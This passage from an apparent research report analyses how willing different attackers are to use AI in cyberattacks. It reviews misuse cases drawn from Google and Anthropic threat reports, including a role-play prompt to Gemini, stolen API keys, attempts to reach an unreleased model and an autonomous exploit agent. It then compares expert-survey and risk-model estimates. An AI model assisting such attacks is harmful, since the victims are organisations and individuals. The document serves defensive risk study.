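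Google has seen the same pattern among hackers from several countries. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. A China-linked group told Gemini, Google's AI model, to act as a security expert and look for flaws in routers. Hackers linked to Russia sent Ukrainian organisations malware that AI had padded with useless code to disguise its purpose. *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025* reports that Iran's APT42 used Gemini for the less technical job of researching targets and inventing personas to approach them.

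State-linked hackers also borrow criminals' tools. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that a China-linked espionage group used AI models to write exploit scripts and used Shai-Hulud, the npm worm, to steal credentials after breaking in. The group used the worm inside a victim's systems, which is very different from releasing it into a public registry, so the case doesn't show that the group would launch a worm of its own.

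### Students with an exploit workshop

GTG-10007, one of Anthropic's cases, is hard to place in any class of attacker. It was a team of Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates. One was interviewing for a job in offensive operations at a Chinese security company. The team targeted about 50 organisations, including government agencies in several regions. Its AI agents searched for flaws around the clock and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month.

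Anthropic calls this an espionage operation, and the team's automated collection of military documents matched a state's priorities. But Anthropic says the team concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which is odd because hackers usually have most to fear from their own government. The students may have been practising, working for someone or trying to impress employers.

The case shows a problem with using the five classes to predict willingness. The classes reflect ability, so AI that makes individuals more capable moves them into a higher class, but they keep their own motives. If thousands of students joined TA3, the class would no longer behave like the 100 to 1,000 criminal and terrorist groups that GovAI has in mind, and past attacks by such groups would be a poor guide to what the class would do.

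### Criminals and the first AI-built zero-day

In its May 2026 tracker, Google Threat Intelligence Group also described the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. Prominent cybercriminals had joined forces to use the exploit against many targets at once. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra login check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser, which Google did not name. Google has high confidence that the criminals used an AI model both to find the flaw and to exploit it, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google doesn't believe the model was Gemini.

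The exploit was not elite, since it required a valid username and password. It may never have worked in practice. Google says that its discovery may have prevented the attack, while SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' mistakes probably interfered. The plan matters more than the outcome for measuring willingness, and these criminals had a zero-day and intended to use it on a large scale.

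John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* that criminals often use zero-days in fast mass attacks. Extortion makes it hard for them to keep using a zero-day for long, so they do best to use it quickly on as many victims as they can. The attackers who exploited flaws in Oracle's business software in 2025 had already done much the same. Unlike a state, an extortionist loses very little by revealing an exploit, so cheaper zero-days should increase mass exploitation by criminals sooner than they change what states do.

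Most criminals in these reports didn't need a zero-day. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large extortion operation that relied on Claude Code. Later cases are faster and bigger. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, used Claude to search for passwords and access keys that companies had left exposed. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to look for keys inside. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In one case, according to Anthropic, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

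Google's investigators found a comparable case in the second quarter of 2026. An attacker who apparently wanted money broke into one organisation's cloud systems, then used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of other people's credentials in under six hours. But Google said in September that it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security.

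### From patch to break-in without a person

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a tracker describing exploit_agent, a program that compares software before and after a security patch to work out what the patch fixed. The program then writes an exploit and attacks systems whose owners have not yet installed the patch. It does not ask a person for approval. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that this was the first case Google had identified in which an attacker used AI to automate everything from finding the flaw to breaking in.

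Google found Russian-language comments in one copy of exploit_agent, and the operator seemed to be targeting French websites in media, entertainment and education. The operator's motive is unclear. The same tracker covers an August campaign in which attackers used AI to compile target lists and attack hundreds of organisations that ran PaperCut, a program for managing printers.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months. Google may still place full autonomy in the future because breaking in is only the first step of most attacks. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Hultquist says that attackers currently go mostly after known flaws that nobody has fixed, "just with much greater speed and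 scale".

The speed of exploit development matters because several earlier arguments about restraint depend on patches. Halstead and Righetti, for instance, thought that hobbyists with the leaked NSA tools ran out of time in 2017. If software can turn a patch into an exploit before most users have installed the patch, willing amateurs will have more time for the rest of the attack.

### One hacktivist and 832 banned accounts

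The best evidence on lone attackers comes from the spring of 2026, when a French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software providers. For a month the campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys, which are codes that let a program use an AI model and charge the key's owner.

The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on their list. Claude helped develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, and the exploit worked against at least four victims. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from a political campaign platform, then built a search engine on the dark web where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

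The hacktivist worked alone, had a zero-day and had no financial motive, which is close to the situation that GovAI worries about in its model. The hacktivist wanted to hurt particular people and chose victims accordingly. It isn't clear how many WordPress sites were vulnerable, so we can't tell whether the hacktivist passed up a chance to do much wider damage.

Anthropic concludes from such cases that skill no longer separates states from smaller groups and that the main difference is now intent. If that were generally true, willingness would be the most important factor in a risk model. But Anthropic also says that these are its most notable cases, not typical misuse, and the broader evidence suggests that most attackers have gained much less.

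Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of the users (560) had sought help with malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used AI to move between computers inside a victim's network. The share of users Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

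The score could have risen without attackers becoming more willing. It adds together the threat the user poses, the help the model gave and the actual or potential harm, so a more useful model can raise it on its own. Guru and colleagues also say that better detection may explain part of the increase.

They also sorted 13,873 observed actions by purpose. Roughly 390 of them, or 2.8%, fell under "impact", which includes destroying data, encrypting it for ransom and disrupting services. The share of users who wanted to do damage could be higher, because deleting files is easy for someone who has already broken in, and a destructive attacker might ask for help with every step except that one.

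### What criminals say about AI on their forums

Developers' reports cover people who have adopted AI, while forums also show what the rest of the criminal underground thinks of it. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages held by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. They found 97,895 threads from between November 2022 and December 2025 that matched AI-related keywords, and analysed 3,203 of them by hand.

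They conclude that AI has caused little disruption. Skilled members use it as programmers elsewhere do, to check for errors and write routine code. Unskilled members get little from it because they can already download scripts that work. The largest effects are in businesses that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search results, running social media bots and some romance scams. Tools advertised as uncensored AI for criminals attracted much interest but very little discussion of whether they were useful.

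An automated classifier flagged only 2.7% of the threads that matched the keywords as about AI-assisted coding, and about a fifth of those were irrelevant. The low share is unsurprising, since the keywords included "model" and "prompt".

Interest may have grown quickly since then. Hughes and colleagues later extended their collection to 10 July 2026, and the number of matching threads rose to 175,290. If all the additional threads were new, forum members started about 11,000 a month in the first half of 2026, up from about 2,600 a month before that. Some of the additional threads could be older ones collected late, and a thread that mentions AI may have nothing to do with using it for crime.

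*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of the dark-web forum Dread, found a similar gap between talk and use. It divides discussions of fraud into six stages. The two stages in which criminals carry out the fraud and get the money out contained only 8 AI-related events out of more than 1,000. AI first came up in those two stages 18 and 27 months after the release of ChatGPT. In discussions about acquiring skills and tools, AI had become so ordinary that posts about it drew no more attention than other posts.

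The two studies are most informative about hobbyists and small-time criminals, who talk about AI a good deal but seem to have made little practical use of it in their crimes. That doesn't necessarily mean they are less willing to attack, since a beginner may ignore AI because an old script already works. Neither study is about elite exploits. Hughes and colleagues deliberately leave out states and serious organised crime, and people planning a major attack may not discuss it on a forum anyway.

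### Lack of access or lack of interest

Attackers may also have made limited use of AI because they can't get the strongest models. Guru and colleagues say that Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit flaws almost as well as the most skilled human researchers. In June 2026, when they wrote, Anthropic was studying the offensive abilities of its most capable model before making it widely available. The company's safeguards automatically block requests for things like ransomware. People whose defensive work could also help attackers can apply to a verification programme. Attackers therefore have no authorised way to use the full abilities of these models.

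So far the restrictions seem to have held for cyberattacks. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models up to August 2026, and all the cyber cases in its September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic could have missed some malicious activity.

At least one criminal group, the Russian-speaking GTG-50020, has tried to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group used to break into hotel booking platforms and financial technology companies, but then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, and all of them failed. Cost also limits attackers' use of AI. Help Net Security reports that Google considers the price of premium models and computing power one of the main barriers. This helps explain why so many attackers steal API keys.

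Among criminals who already attack companies, low use of the strongest models mostly reflects lack of access. Nobody knows whether the same is true of hobbyists, because few of them have had the choice. The record since 2025 covers AI systems that speed up ordinary hacking, so we cannot infer from it what a million hobbyists would do with a system that reliably produced elite exploits.

### Old aims at greater speed

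Sorted by apparent aim, the main cases look like this:

| Aim | Cases | What AI seems to have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | GTG-1002, GTG-20006, GTG-10007, APT45 | Fewer people can attack more targets and replace detected malware quickly |
| Theft | The six-hour credential campaign, North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency platforms | Attackers can steal from many victims within hours |
| Extortion | ShinyHunters affiliates, GTG-50020, probably the group behind the May zero-day | Attackers can search unfamiliar systems for valuable data without understanding them |
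| Political exposure | GTG-50029 | One person can do the work of a team |
| Destruction | None of these cases | No evidence |

The lack of destructive cases is informative because many of these attackers were in a position to destroy something. ShinyHunters affiliates had full control of a victim's cloud systems and could presumably have wiped them. The operators who attacked an energy company claimed that they could control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. The hacktivist tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back, which takes about as much effort as deleting them. All of these attackers used their access for purposes other than destruction, as criminals had done with EternalBlue in 2017.

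The cases also support the earlier argument that cheaper attacks would lead criminals to attempt more theft without making them more willing to use worms. Anthropic also argues that because AI reduces the skill and labour each campaign needs, attackers can profit from victims who were not worth the trouble before.

Two developments might mean that attackers have become more willing to use advanced cyber weapons. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google finds that attackers who use AI agents are giving up stealth for speed and leaving plenty of traces. This is more likely because they expect to finish before anyone can respond than because they have become less afraid of getting caught. A trace in a company's logs also attracts far less attention than a worm that makes the news.

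Second, some attackers have stopped approving each attack. GTG-1002's operators approved every important step, but exploit_agent's operator could start the program and let it choose when to attack. One human decision can therefore lead to any number of attempts, so the attempt rate depends on computing power as well as on how often people want to attack. Anyone who runs such a program also accepts some of the loss of control that comes with releasing a worm. But exploit_agent's operator appears to have limited it to a particular set of French websites, which the makers of WannaCry and NotPetya could not have done.

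### Attackers who leave no record

Each company sees only part of what attackers do. Anthropic's records cover only people who use Claude. Google also learns from Mandiant, its incident response business, but only when a victim calls for help. Both choose which cases to publish. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major trend, and AI developers have an interest in showing that they catch people.

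Careless attackers are the easiest to catch. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed several access tokens and the address of a server used in the attacks. Google found another attacker's control server open to the internet, and the server was soon managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets. The evidence that AI built the May zero-day came from comments that a more careful criminal would have deleted. Attackers who use stolen API keys are harder to identify, because their activity appears to come from the key's legitimate owner.

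An attacker can avoid AI companies by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that UNC6508, a China-linked group that attacked American medical facilities, ran a local model inside cloud systems it had broken into. Because the model ran locally, no AI company would have had a log of the group's prompts.

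These gaps probably hide destructive plans more than theft, because somebody preparing a worm that could cause billions of dollars in damage has a stronger reason than a data thief to avoid a service that keeps records. The absence of such plans from the published cases is therefore weak evidence about careful professionals. It should be stronger evidence about impulsive amateurs, like some of the early worm writers, who would be less likely to take precautions. But if a model simply refused to help an amateur build a worm, the company may not have considered the request worth publishing.

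## What experts and forecasters estimate

Researchers have used expert elicitation, a structured way of getting estimates from experts or skilled forecasters, because past attacks, leaked messages and records of AI misuse don't provide a probability that a risk model can use. GovAI asked people directly how willing each class of attacker would be to launch a data-damaging worm. SaferAI asked how many attackers there would be and how often they would try.

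### GovAI's survey

Halstead and Righetti ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people by email and paid those who took part an average of about $700. Some were experts on cybersecurity or on AI's effects on it, whom Halstead and Righetti picked largely because they were easy to reach. The others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

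Halstead and Righetti tested the questions on small groups twice before the main survey. They gave respondents a 16-page abridged draft of their study but left out their own estimates to avoid influencing the answers.

In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight experts answered questions about a three-month period. The second wave ran in December 2025 and January 2026 and extended the period to a year. Respondents could also take account of Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. Thirteen superforecasters answered again, but only four experts did.

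The willingness figures come from the second wave, in which respondents estimated the probability that at least one actor in each class "would be willing, over a year, to launch a data-damaging worm attack" if it were capable. The table compares their median answers with the authors' estimates.

| Class | Authors | Authors' 90% range | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1, hobbyists | 99% | 98–100% | 90% | 99% |
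| TA2, individual professionals | 85% | 70–100% | 85% | 99% |
| TA3, organised groups | 4% | 2–5% | 60% | 90% |
| TA4, capable states | 4% | 2–5% | 57% | 18% |
| TA5, most capable states | 3% | 1–5% | 35% | 5% |

The close agreement on hobbyists means less than it seems to, because there are so many of them. One respondent could put the typical hobbyist's willingness at five in a million and another at one in 1,000, a 200-fold difference, and both could still answer 99% or more.

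For organised groups, the superforecasters' median is more than 20 times the paper's figure. Experts and superforecasters are closer to each other on organised groups than on states. Superforecasters think a capable state is far less likely to launch a worm than some criminal or terrorist group is, while experts see almost no difference.

Estimates varied just as much within the groups. Halstead and Righetti report that answers from both experts and superforecasters ranged from close to 0% to more than 60% for every class.

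They say they have low confidence in their own estimates for TA3, TA4 and TA5, which they based mainly on the historical record. Yet their 90% ranges for those classes are only a few percentage points wide, and the experts' medians fall far outside all three. When they were unsure how capable TA3 and TA4 actors were, they moved their estimates roughly into line with the survey, but they did not do the same for willingness. They may have had good reasons to trust the record over the survey's 17 respondents, but given their low confidence, their ranges should have been wider.

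### Whether everyone answered the same question

The question asked about at least one actor in the class, but some respondents may have estimated the willingness of a typical actor. If each of 100 organised groups independently has a 4% chance of being willing, there is a 98% chance that at least one is. Two people with identical views of criminal gangs could therefore answer 4% and 98% because they read the question differently.

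The near-zero answers for hobbyists suggest that some respondents were thinking of one hobbyist rather than the whole class. If the class contains a million people, a 5% chance that at least one is willing implies that each has about a 1 in 20 million chance of being willing. Hardly anyone who has read about the early worms would believe that. These respondents may instead have had a much stricter idea of what counts as a worm attack.

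The same problem affects the estimates for states. GovAI's model treats each state as one actor, but the results table labels TA4 as a "team of 100 state-level hackers" and TA5 as a team of 1,000. If respondents saw similar labels, some may have counted each state's teams separately, as specialists usually do. That might help explain why the experts gave higher figures for states than the superforecasters did.

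The definition of a data-damaging worm is also open to interpretation, because it requires damage to data on "a large number of systems" without giving a number. Halstead and Righetti seem to have had something very destructive in mind, since they justify their low figure for TA3 partly by saying that no criminal group has released a worm while foreseeing destruction across a country or the world. A respondent who counted smaller outbreaks would reasonably give a much higher figure. The second wave of the npm worm, which deleted files when it couldn't steal credentials, appeared in November 2025, weeks before respondents began answering. Anyone who counted it would have had a recent example of thieves releasing a worm that destroys data.

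"Willing" is ambiguous as well. If a state would release a worm only during a major war, one respondent might answer 50%, the chance of release during such a war, while another might account for how rare these wars are and answer 1%. Halstead and Righetti themselves estimate the probability that an actor able to succeed will attack in a given year, so they clearly meant the second reading.

Wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap between experts and superforecasters. In the first wave, respondents estimated the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026, supposing that AI had enabled a quarter of individual professional hackers to develop elite exploits. The median expert said 41% and the median superforecaster 15%. The experts were more pessimistic even though this question had a clear damage threshold and did not ask about classes of actors. But the answers also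 reflect views about capability and defences, so the gap may have little to do with attackers' motives.

### Comparing the answers with the record

The experts' median estimate of 35% for the willingness of the most capable states looks too high if they meant a worm like NotPetya. They thought such a state had a 94% chance of being able to develop an elite exploit and a 98% chance of being able to do the remaining work. Multiplying the three medians gives a 32% chance of an attack each year. If the risk had been that high every year from 2018 to 2025, the chance of no attack in that period would have been only about 4%. Halstead and Righetti count no data-damaging worm in those years that caused at least $1 billion in damage.

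The superforecasters' medians give about a 68% chance of no attack by the same calculation, so they fit the record much better. The calculation is crude because each median may come from a different person and the risks in successive years are not independent. The experts' figure would also be easier to defend if they had smaller attacks in mind, such as the 2022 attacks in which Russia wiped Ukrainian computers.

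The record is much weaker evidence about the superforecasters' 90% estimate of willingness for organised groups. Their median estimates were a 25% chance that such a group could develop an elite exploit and a 50% chance that it could complete the rest of the worm. Combined with 90% willingness, these give about an 11% chance of an attack each year and a 38% chance of no attacks in eight years. Eight years without an attack is therefore quite consistent with criminals who are very willing but usually lack the means. It is also consistent with the paper's 4% estimate, so the record can't be used to choose between the two.

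### SaferAI's Delphi study

Murray and colleagues asked experts how AI would change the numbers of attackers and attempts, and did not use the word "willing". They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These experts worked on only one of the nine models, the one covering ransomware attacks by organised groups on small and medium-sized companies.

They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, compare their reasoning and then revise. In the first round, each expert gave a best guess for every question, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the percentage chance that the true value lay between them. Experts also explained their reasoning. They then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and afterwards each gave a second set of estimates alone. GovAI's respondents had no such discussion, and Halstead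 and Righetti suggest using the Delphi method in a future survey.

For each question, the experts were to suppose that an AI system could solve a particular test problem, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in real software. They then estimated one factor in the model, such as how many groups would carry out these attacks, how often each group would try, or how likely an attempt would be to get into a victim's network. The model had ten factors, and the researchers used five problems of increasing difficulty for each, so every expert had to answer 50 questions per round.

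Experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack than about the probability of success. They also disagreed more about those three quantities as the test problems got harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed much the same.

Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts may be unsure what an AI system's ability to solve hard test problems means for real attacks. The type of number also matters, because a probability can't exceed 100% but a count has no upper limit. If an attack step succeeds 25% of the time without AI, an expert can multiply that by four at most, but one expert could predict twice as many attackers and another 50 times as many.

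A third reason may be that a test problem is fairly good evidence of whether AI can help someone break into a network, but not of how many more people would want to. Experts have to estimate that from their own understanding of cybercriminals. Motives can't be the whole explanation, because estimates of damage per attack also varied widely, and damage depends much less on how many people want to attack. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask what share of existing groups would attack at least once in a year, since that answer can't exceed 100% either.

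Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts with unusual views were less sure of them, as people with the same information arguably should be. For each expert, they measured the correlation between how far an estimate was from the group average and how wide a range the expert gave. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts were about as confident when their estimates were far from the average as when they were close to it. This measures consistency more than accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong.

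A few answers were plainly odd. One expert estimated a factor at only a third of its level without AI, apparently having overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same estimate for every test problem, however hard. In a group of nine, one or two careless respondents can noticeably change an average. A few very high estimates can change it even more, and the average total risk from the human experts was above the middle half of the results.

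### Language models in place of experts

The Delphi study took so much of the experts' time that Murray and colleagues tried replacing them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and had the model answer as each one. They gave it the starting figures and told it to work through the steps needed to solve each test problem before making an estimate. A human expert later checked the results for implausible values.

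For the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When Murray and colleagues combined all the factors, the human experts' estimates gave a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts' did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

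If the simulated experts underestimate the numbers of attackers and attempts, SaferAI's models will understate how strongly attackers would respond to better AI. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their language-model results may underestimate total risk. But the human estimates could equally be too high, and the study has no data on real outcomes against which to check either set of estimates.

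The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than the humans', but this is poor evidence that they were right, because all five simulated experts came from one language model and probably shared most of its errors. They sometimes predicted a smaller effect from an AI system that could solve a harder problem, even though, according to the instructions, it could solve all the easier ones too. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have ranked the problems by difficulty better than they had. They also note that the human experts saw all the problems together, which may have encouraged them to give estimates that rose steadily with difficulty.

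Language models that simulate experts can cheaply fill in thousands of estimates and help identify which ones affect the result. They are much less useful for learning about attackers' motives, because they draw on the same incomplete published accounts that left the human experts disagreeing.

### How accurate such judgements are

There is good evidence that some people forecast better than others. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters kept up their performance over several years of geopolitical questions. Forecasters in tournaments learn how well they did once the outcomes are known, but many of GovAI's questions were hypothetical, so the answers can't be scored.

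Even when an actor is capable, a single year without an attack is weak evidence of how willing it is to attack. If a TA4 state certainly could launch a worm, the paper's estimate implies a 96% chance of no attack by that class in a given year, and the superforecasters' estimate implies 82%. It would take many years without an attack to tell which estimate was better.

Halstead and Righetti defend using medians by citing research showing that a group's combined estimate is usually more accurate than those of its members. They argue that random and systematic errors both tend to cancel out. Random errors do, but a shared bias remains in the median however many people take part. Every respondent read the same 16-page briefing, so an omission in it could have pushed all the answers in one direction. Some of the experts had also commented on drafts of the study.

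The expert medians are especially unreliable because only four experts answered. A median of four answers is the average of the middle two, so the 57% for capable states may not be close to any of the four experts' views. They were not a random sample of cybersecurity experts, and even if they had been, there would be a one in eight chance that the median view of the whole field fell outside the range of their answers.

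Some other answers in the survey look wrong. The median expert estimated that, with no further progress in AI, data-damaging worms would cause about $15 billion of damage a year, and the median superforecaster estimated about $10 billion. An estimate based on the record since 2009 is about $1 billion, and Halstead and Righetti call the survey figures implausible. Much of the excess may come from the tiny probabilities respondents gave to enormous disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected yearly total. People have almost no experience that would help them tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance.

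Respondents also seem to have underestimated how fast AI would improve. They estimated when AI would enable a quarter of individual professional hackers to develop elite exploits within three months. Halstead and Righetti give the experts' median as 2031 in one place and 2032 in another, and the superforecasters' as 2029 or 2030. Claude Mythos appeared in early 2026. An earlier Claude model had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on a set of Firefox flaws, and Mythos produced 181 on the same set. Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable version without safeguards would already meet their standard.

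The low estimates of states' willingness are the most likely to be out of date, because respondents answered when powerful exploits were still scarce and states had more reason to save them. Misjudging AI progress doesn't make the willingness estimates wrong, since respondents were supposed to assume that the attacker was capable.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed a larger panel of 46 experts and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. A panel of that size gives a much steadier median than a panel of four, but its estimates are just as hard to check.

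The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a more recent survey of its panel, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026, after Mythos appeared. Both experts and superforecasters thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. Their forecasts combine attackers' willingness with attackers' abilities, the strength of defences and other ways AI could cause harm, so they can't replace GovAI's separate estimates.

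Better evidence can also reduce disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts about a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. After respondents saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved noticeably closer together. A similar trial that gave hackers elite exploits would be unethical, but forecasters could predict which kinds of attacker will use the next leaked hacking tool, and researchers could score at least some of their answers within a few months.

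## How risk models represent willingness

To estimate harm, a modeller has to combine a willingness estimate, such as 4%, with estimates of capability and damage. Some models have a separate term for willingness, while others include it in the number of attacks. This choice can change the result more than tenfold, even when modellers agree about what attackers want.

### GovAI's model

Halstead and Righetti begin with each of the five classes separately. The probability that class i launches a data-damaging worm in a given year is:

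pᵢ = Cᵢ × Wᵢ

C is the capability of a randomly chosen member of the class, and W is the willingness of the class as a whole. The probability of an attack from any class is then:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Each bracket is the probability that one class does not attack, so their product is the probability that none of them does. Adding the five values of p would count a year twice if two classes attacked in it. Multiplying P by D, the damage from one worm, gives the expected damage per year. The marginal risk is the difference that better AI makes:

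Marginal risk = (P with better AI × D) − (P without it × D)

Capability has two parts, the chance of developing an elite exploit and the chance of completing the rest of the worm. The table shows the model applied to Halstead and Righetti's median estimates for a world with no further progress in AI.

| Class | Can develop the exploit | Can complete the worm | Capability | Willingness | Yearly chance of attack |
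|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | About 0% | 1% | About 0% | 99% | About 0% |
| TA2 | 0.1% | 8% | 0.008% | 85% | 0.007% |
| TA3 | 6% | 33% | 2% | 4% | 0.08% |
| TA4 | 33% | 100% | 33% | 4% | 1.3% |
| TA5 | 95% | 100% | 95% | 3% | 2.9% |

Together these give a 4.2% chance of at least one worm in a year. If the worm caused $10 billion in damage, as they estimate NotPetya did, the expected damage would be about $420 million a year. It would be $42 million with WannaCry's $1 billion, and $4.2 billion with $100 billion, which they consider plausible for a worst-case version of either worm. Almost all of this risk comes from states. Hobbyists are the most willing but add almost nothing, because they can't make the exploit.

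### Adding better AI

In the AI scenario from Halstead and Righetti's survey, 25% of individual professional hackers (TA2) can develop elite exploits. The model also requires percentages for the other attacker types, which the scenario doesn't give. A cautious way to fill them in is to assume that groups and states are at least as capable as a lone professional. This raises any group or state percentage below 25% to 25% and leaves the rest unchanged, including the one for hobbyists.

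The next table shows the results for a worm that causes $10 billion in damage. In the third column, AI helps only with the exploit. In the last column, it also lets anyone in TA2 to TA5 who has an exploit complete the worm. The figures come from multiplying medians, which is crude, so they are useful mainly for comparison with one another.

| Source of the medians | No further AI progress | AI writes the exploit | AI also completes the worm |
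|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead and Righetti | 4.2%, $0.42 billion | 6.1%, $0.61 billion | 25%, $2.5 billion |
| Experts | 38%, $3.8 billion | 38%, $3.8 billion | 62%, $6.2 billion |
| Superforecasters | 26%, $2.6 billion | 27%, $2.7 billion | 51%, $5.1 billion |

The biggest difference is between the last two columns. AI that only writes exploits adds between about $45 million and $190 million a year, while AI that also completes the worm adds between $2.1 billion and $2.6 billion. The experts' figures hardly change in the third column because their median estimate of a lone professional's chance of completing the worm is 0%, so an exploit alone would not help that person.

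The three groups' estimates of the risk without better AI differ ninefold, mostly because they disagree about how willing states are. But their estimates of the marginal risk, meaning how much AI would add, are nearly the same if AI helps with the whole worm. All three groups think at least one professional hacker would probably be willing, and most of the risk from states exists with or without better AI, so it isn't part of the increase. The disagreement about states therefore matters much more for estimating today's risk than for estimating marginal risk, as long as AI doesn't change what states are willing to do.

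Halstead and Righetti estimate the marginal risk at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with wide uncertainty. The results for AI that completes the worm fall within that range, and those for AI that only writes exploits fall well below it. Halstead and Righetti also asked respondents to estimate the risk directly, without the model, and two of those estimates suggest that the risk would rise three- to fivefold. In the table, AI that completes the worm multiplies the risk by six using the authors' medians, but by only 1.6 using the experts' and two using the superforecasters', because those two groups' baseline estimates are much higher.

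### SaferAI's model: counting attacks

Murray and colleagues calculate expected yearly harm as:

Harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success depends on every step in the attack, from getting into a network to causing the damage. For example, suppose 200 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $500,000. Together, the gangs make 10,000 attempts a year, succeed 200 times and cause $100 million in damage.

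Willingness and ability both affect the first two factors. If AI doubled the number of gangs, the harm would double whether the newcomers were people who had always wanted to attack but couldn't, or people who could have attacked but didn't think it was worth the trouble. Murray and colleagues' term for an increase in the number of attacks, "volume uplift", covers both cases.

In seven of Murray and colleagues' nine models, the risk was higher with the AI systems available at the time than with little or no AI. All four factors contributed to the increases across the models, and none was consistently the most important. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

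The two approaches differ most for large classes. If the number of hobbyists doubled and the newcomers had the same motives as the rest, the expected harm from hobbyists would double in SaferAI's model. In GovAI's model, class willingness would barely rise, from 99% to 99.99%.

If attackers act independently, a modeller can convert a yearly probability W into an average number of willing attackers per year:

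Average number = −ln(1 − W)

A willingness of 4% corresponds to 0.041 willing attackers a year, or about one every 25 years, so the two measures are nearly equal at this level. But 99% corresponds to 4.6 willing attackers a year and 99.99% to 9.2, so the number of attackers doubles while the percentage rises by less than one point.

### FAIR's probability of action

Companies often estimate cyber risk with Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a standard method that has an explicit term for the attacker's choice:

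Losses per year = contact frequency × probability of action × probability of success

Contact frequency is how often attackers come across the company's systems. The probability of action is the chance that an attacker who comes across a system then attacks it. Analysts estimate this probability from the target's value to the attacker, the effort required and the attacker's risk of getting caught. If attackers scan a company's systems 500 times a year, attack after 1% of those scans and succeed in 10% of their attacks, the company can expect one loss every two years.

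FAIR measures willingness per opportunity, which helps to separate motives from circumstances. An attacker who comes across ten suitable targets a year, and has a 1% chance of attacking each one, has a 9.6% chance of attacking at least once that year. If AI finds the attacker 100 targets instead, the chance rises to 63%, even though the attacker is no more willing to attack any one of them. A modeller who measured willingness per year and held it constant would miss this increase.

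The method suits worms less well. An attacker who releases a worm makes one decision that affects millions of systems, so multiplying a probability of action by the number of systems would count the same decision millions of times. Contact frequency would have to mean something else, such as the number of occasions when the attacker had a working worm and a reason to use it.

### Intent in a Bayesian network

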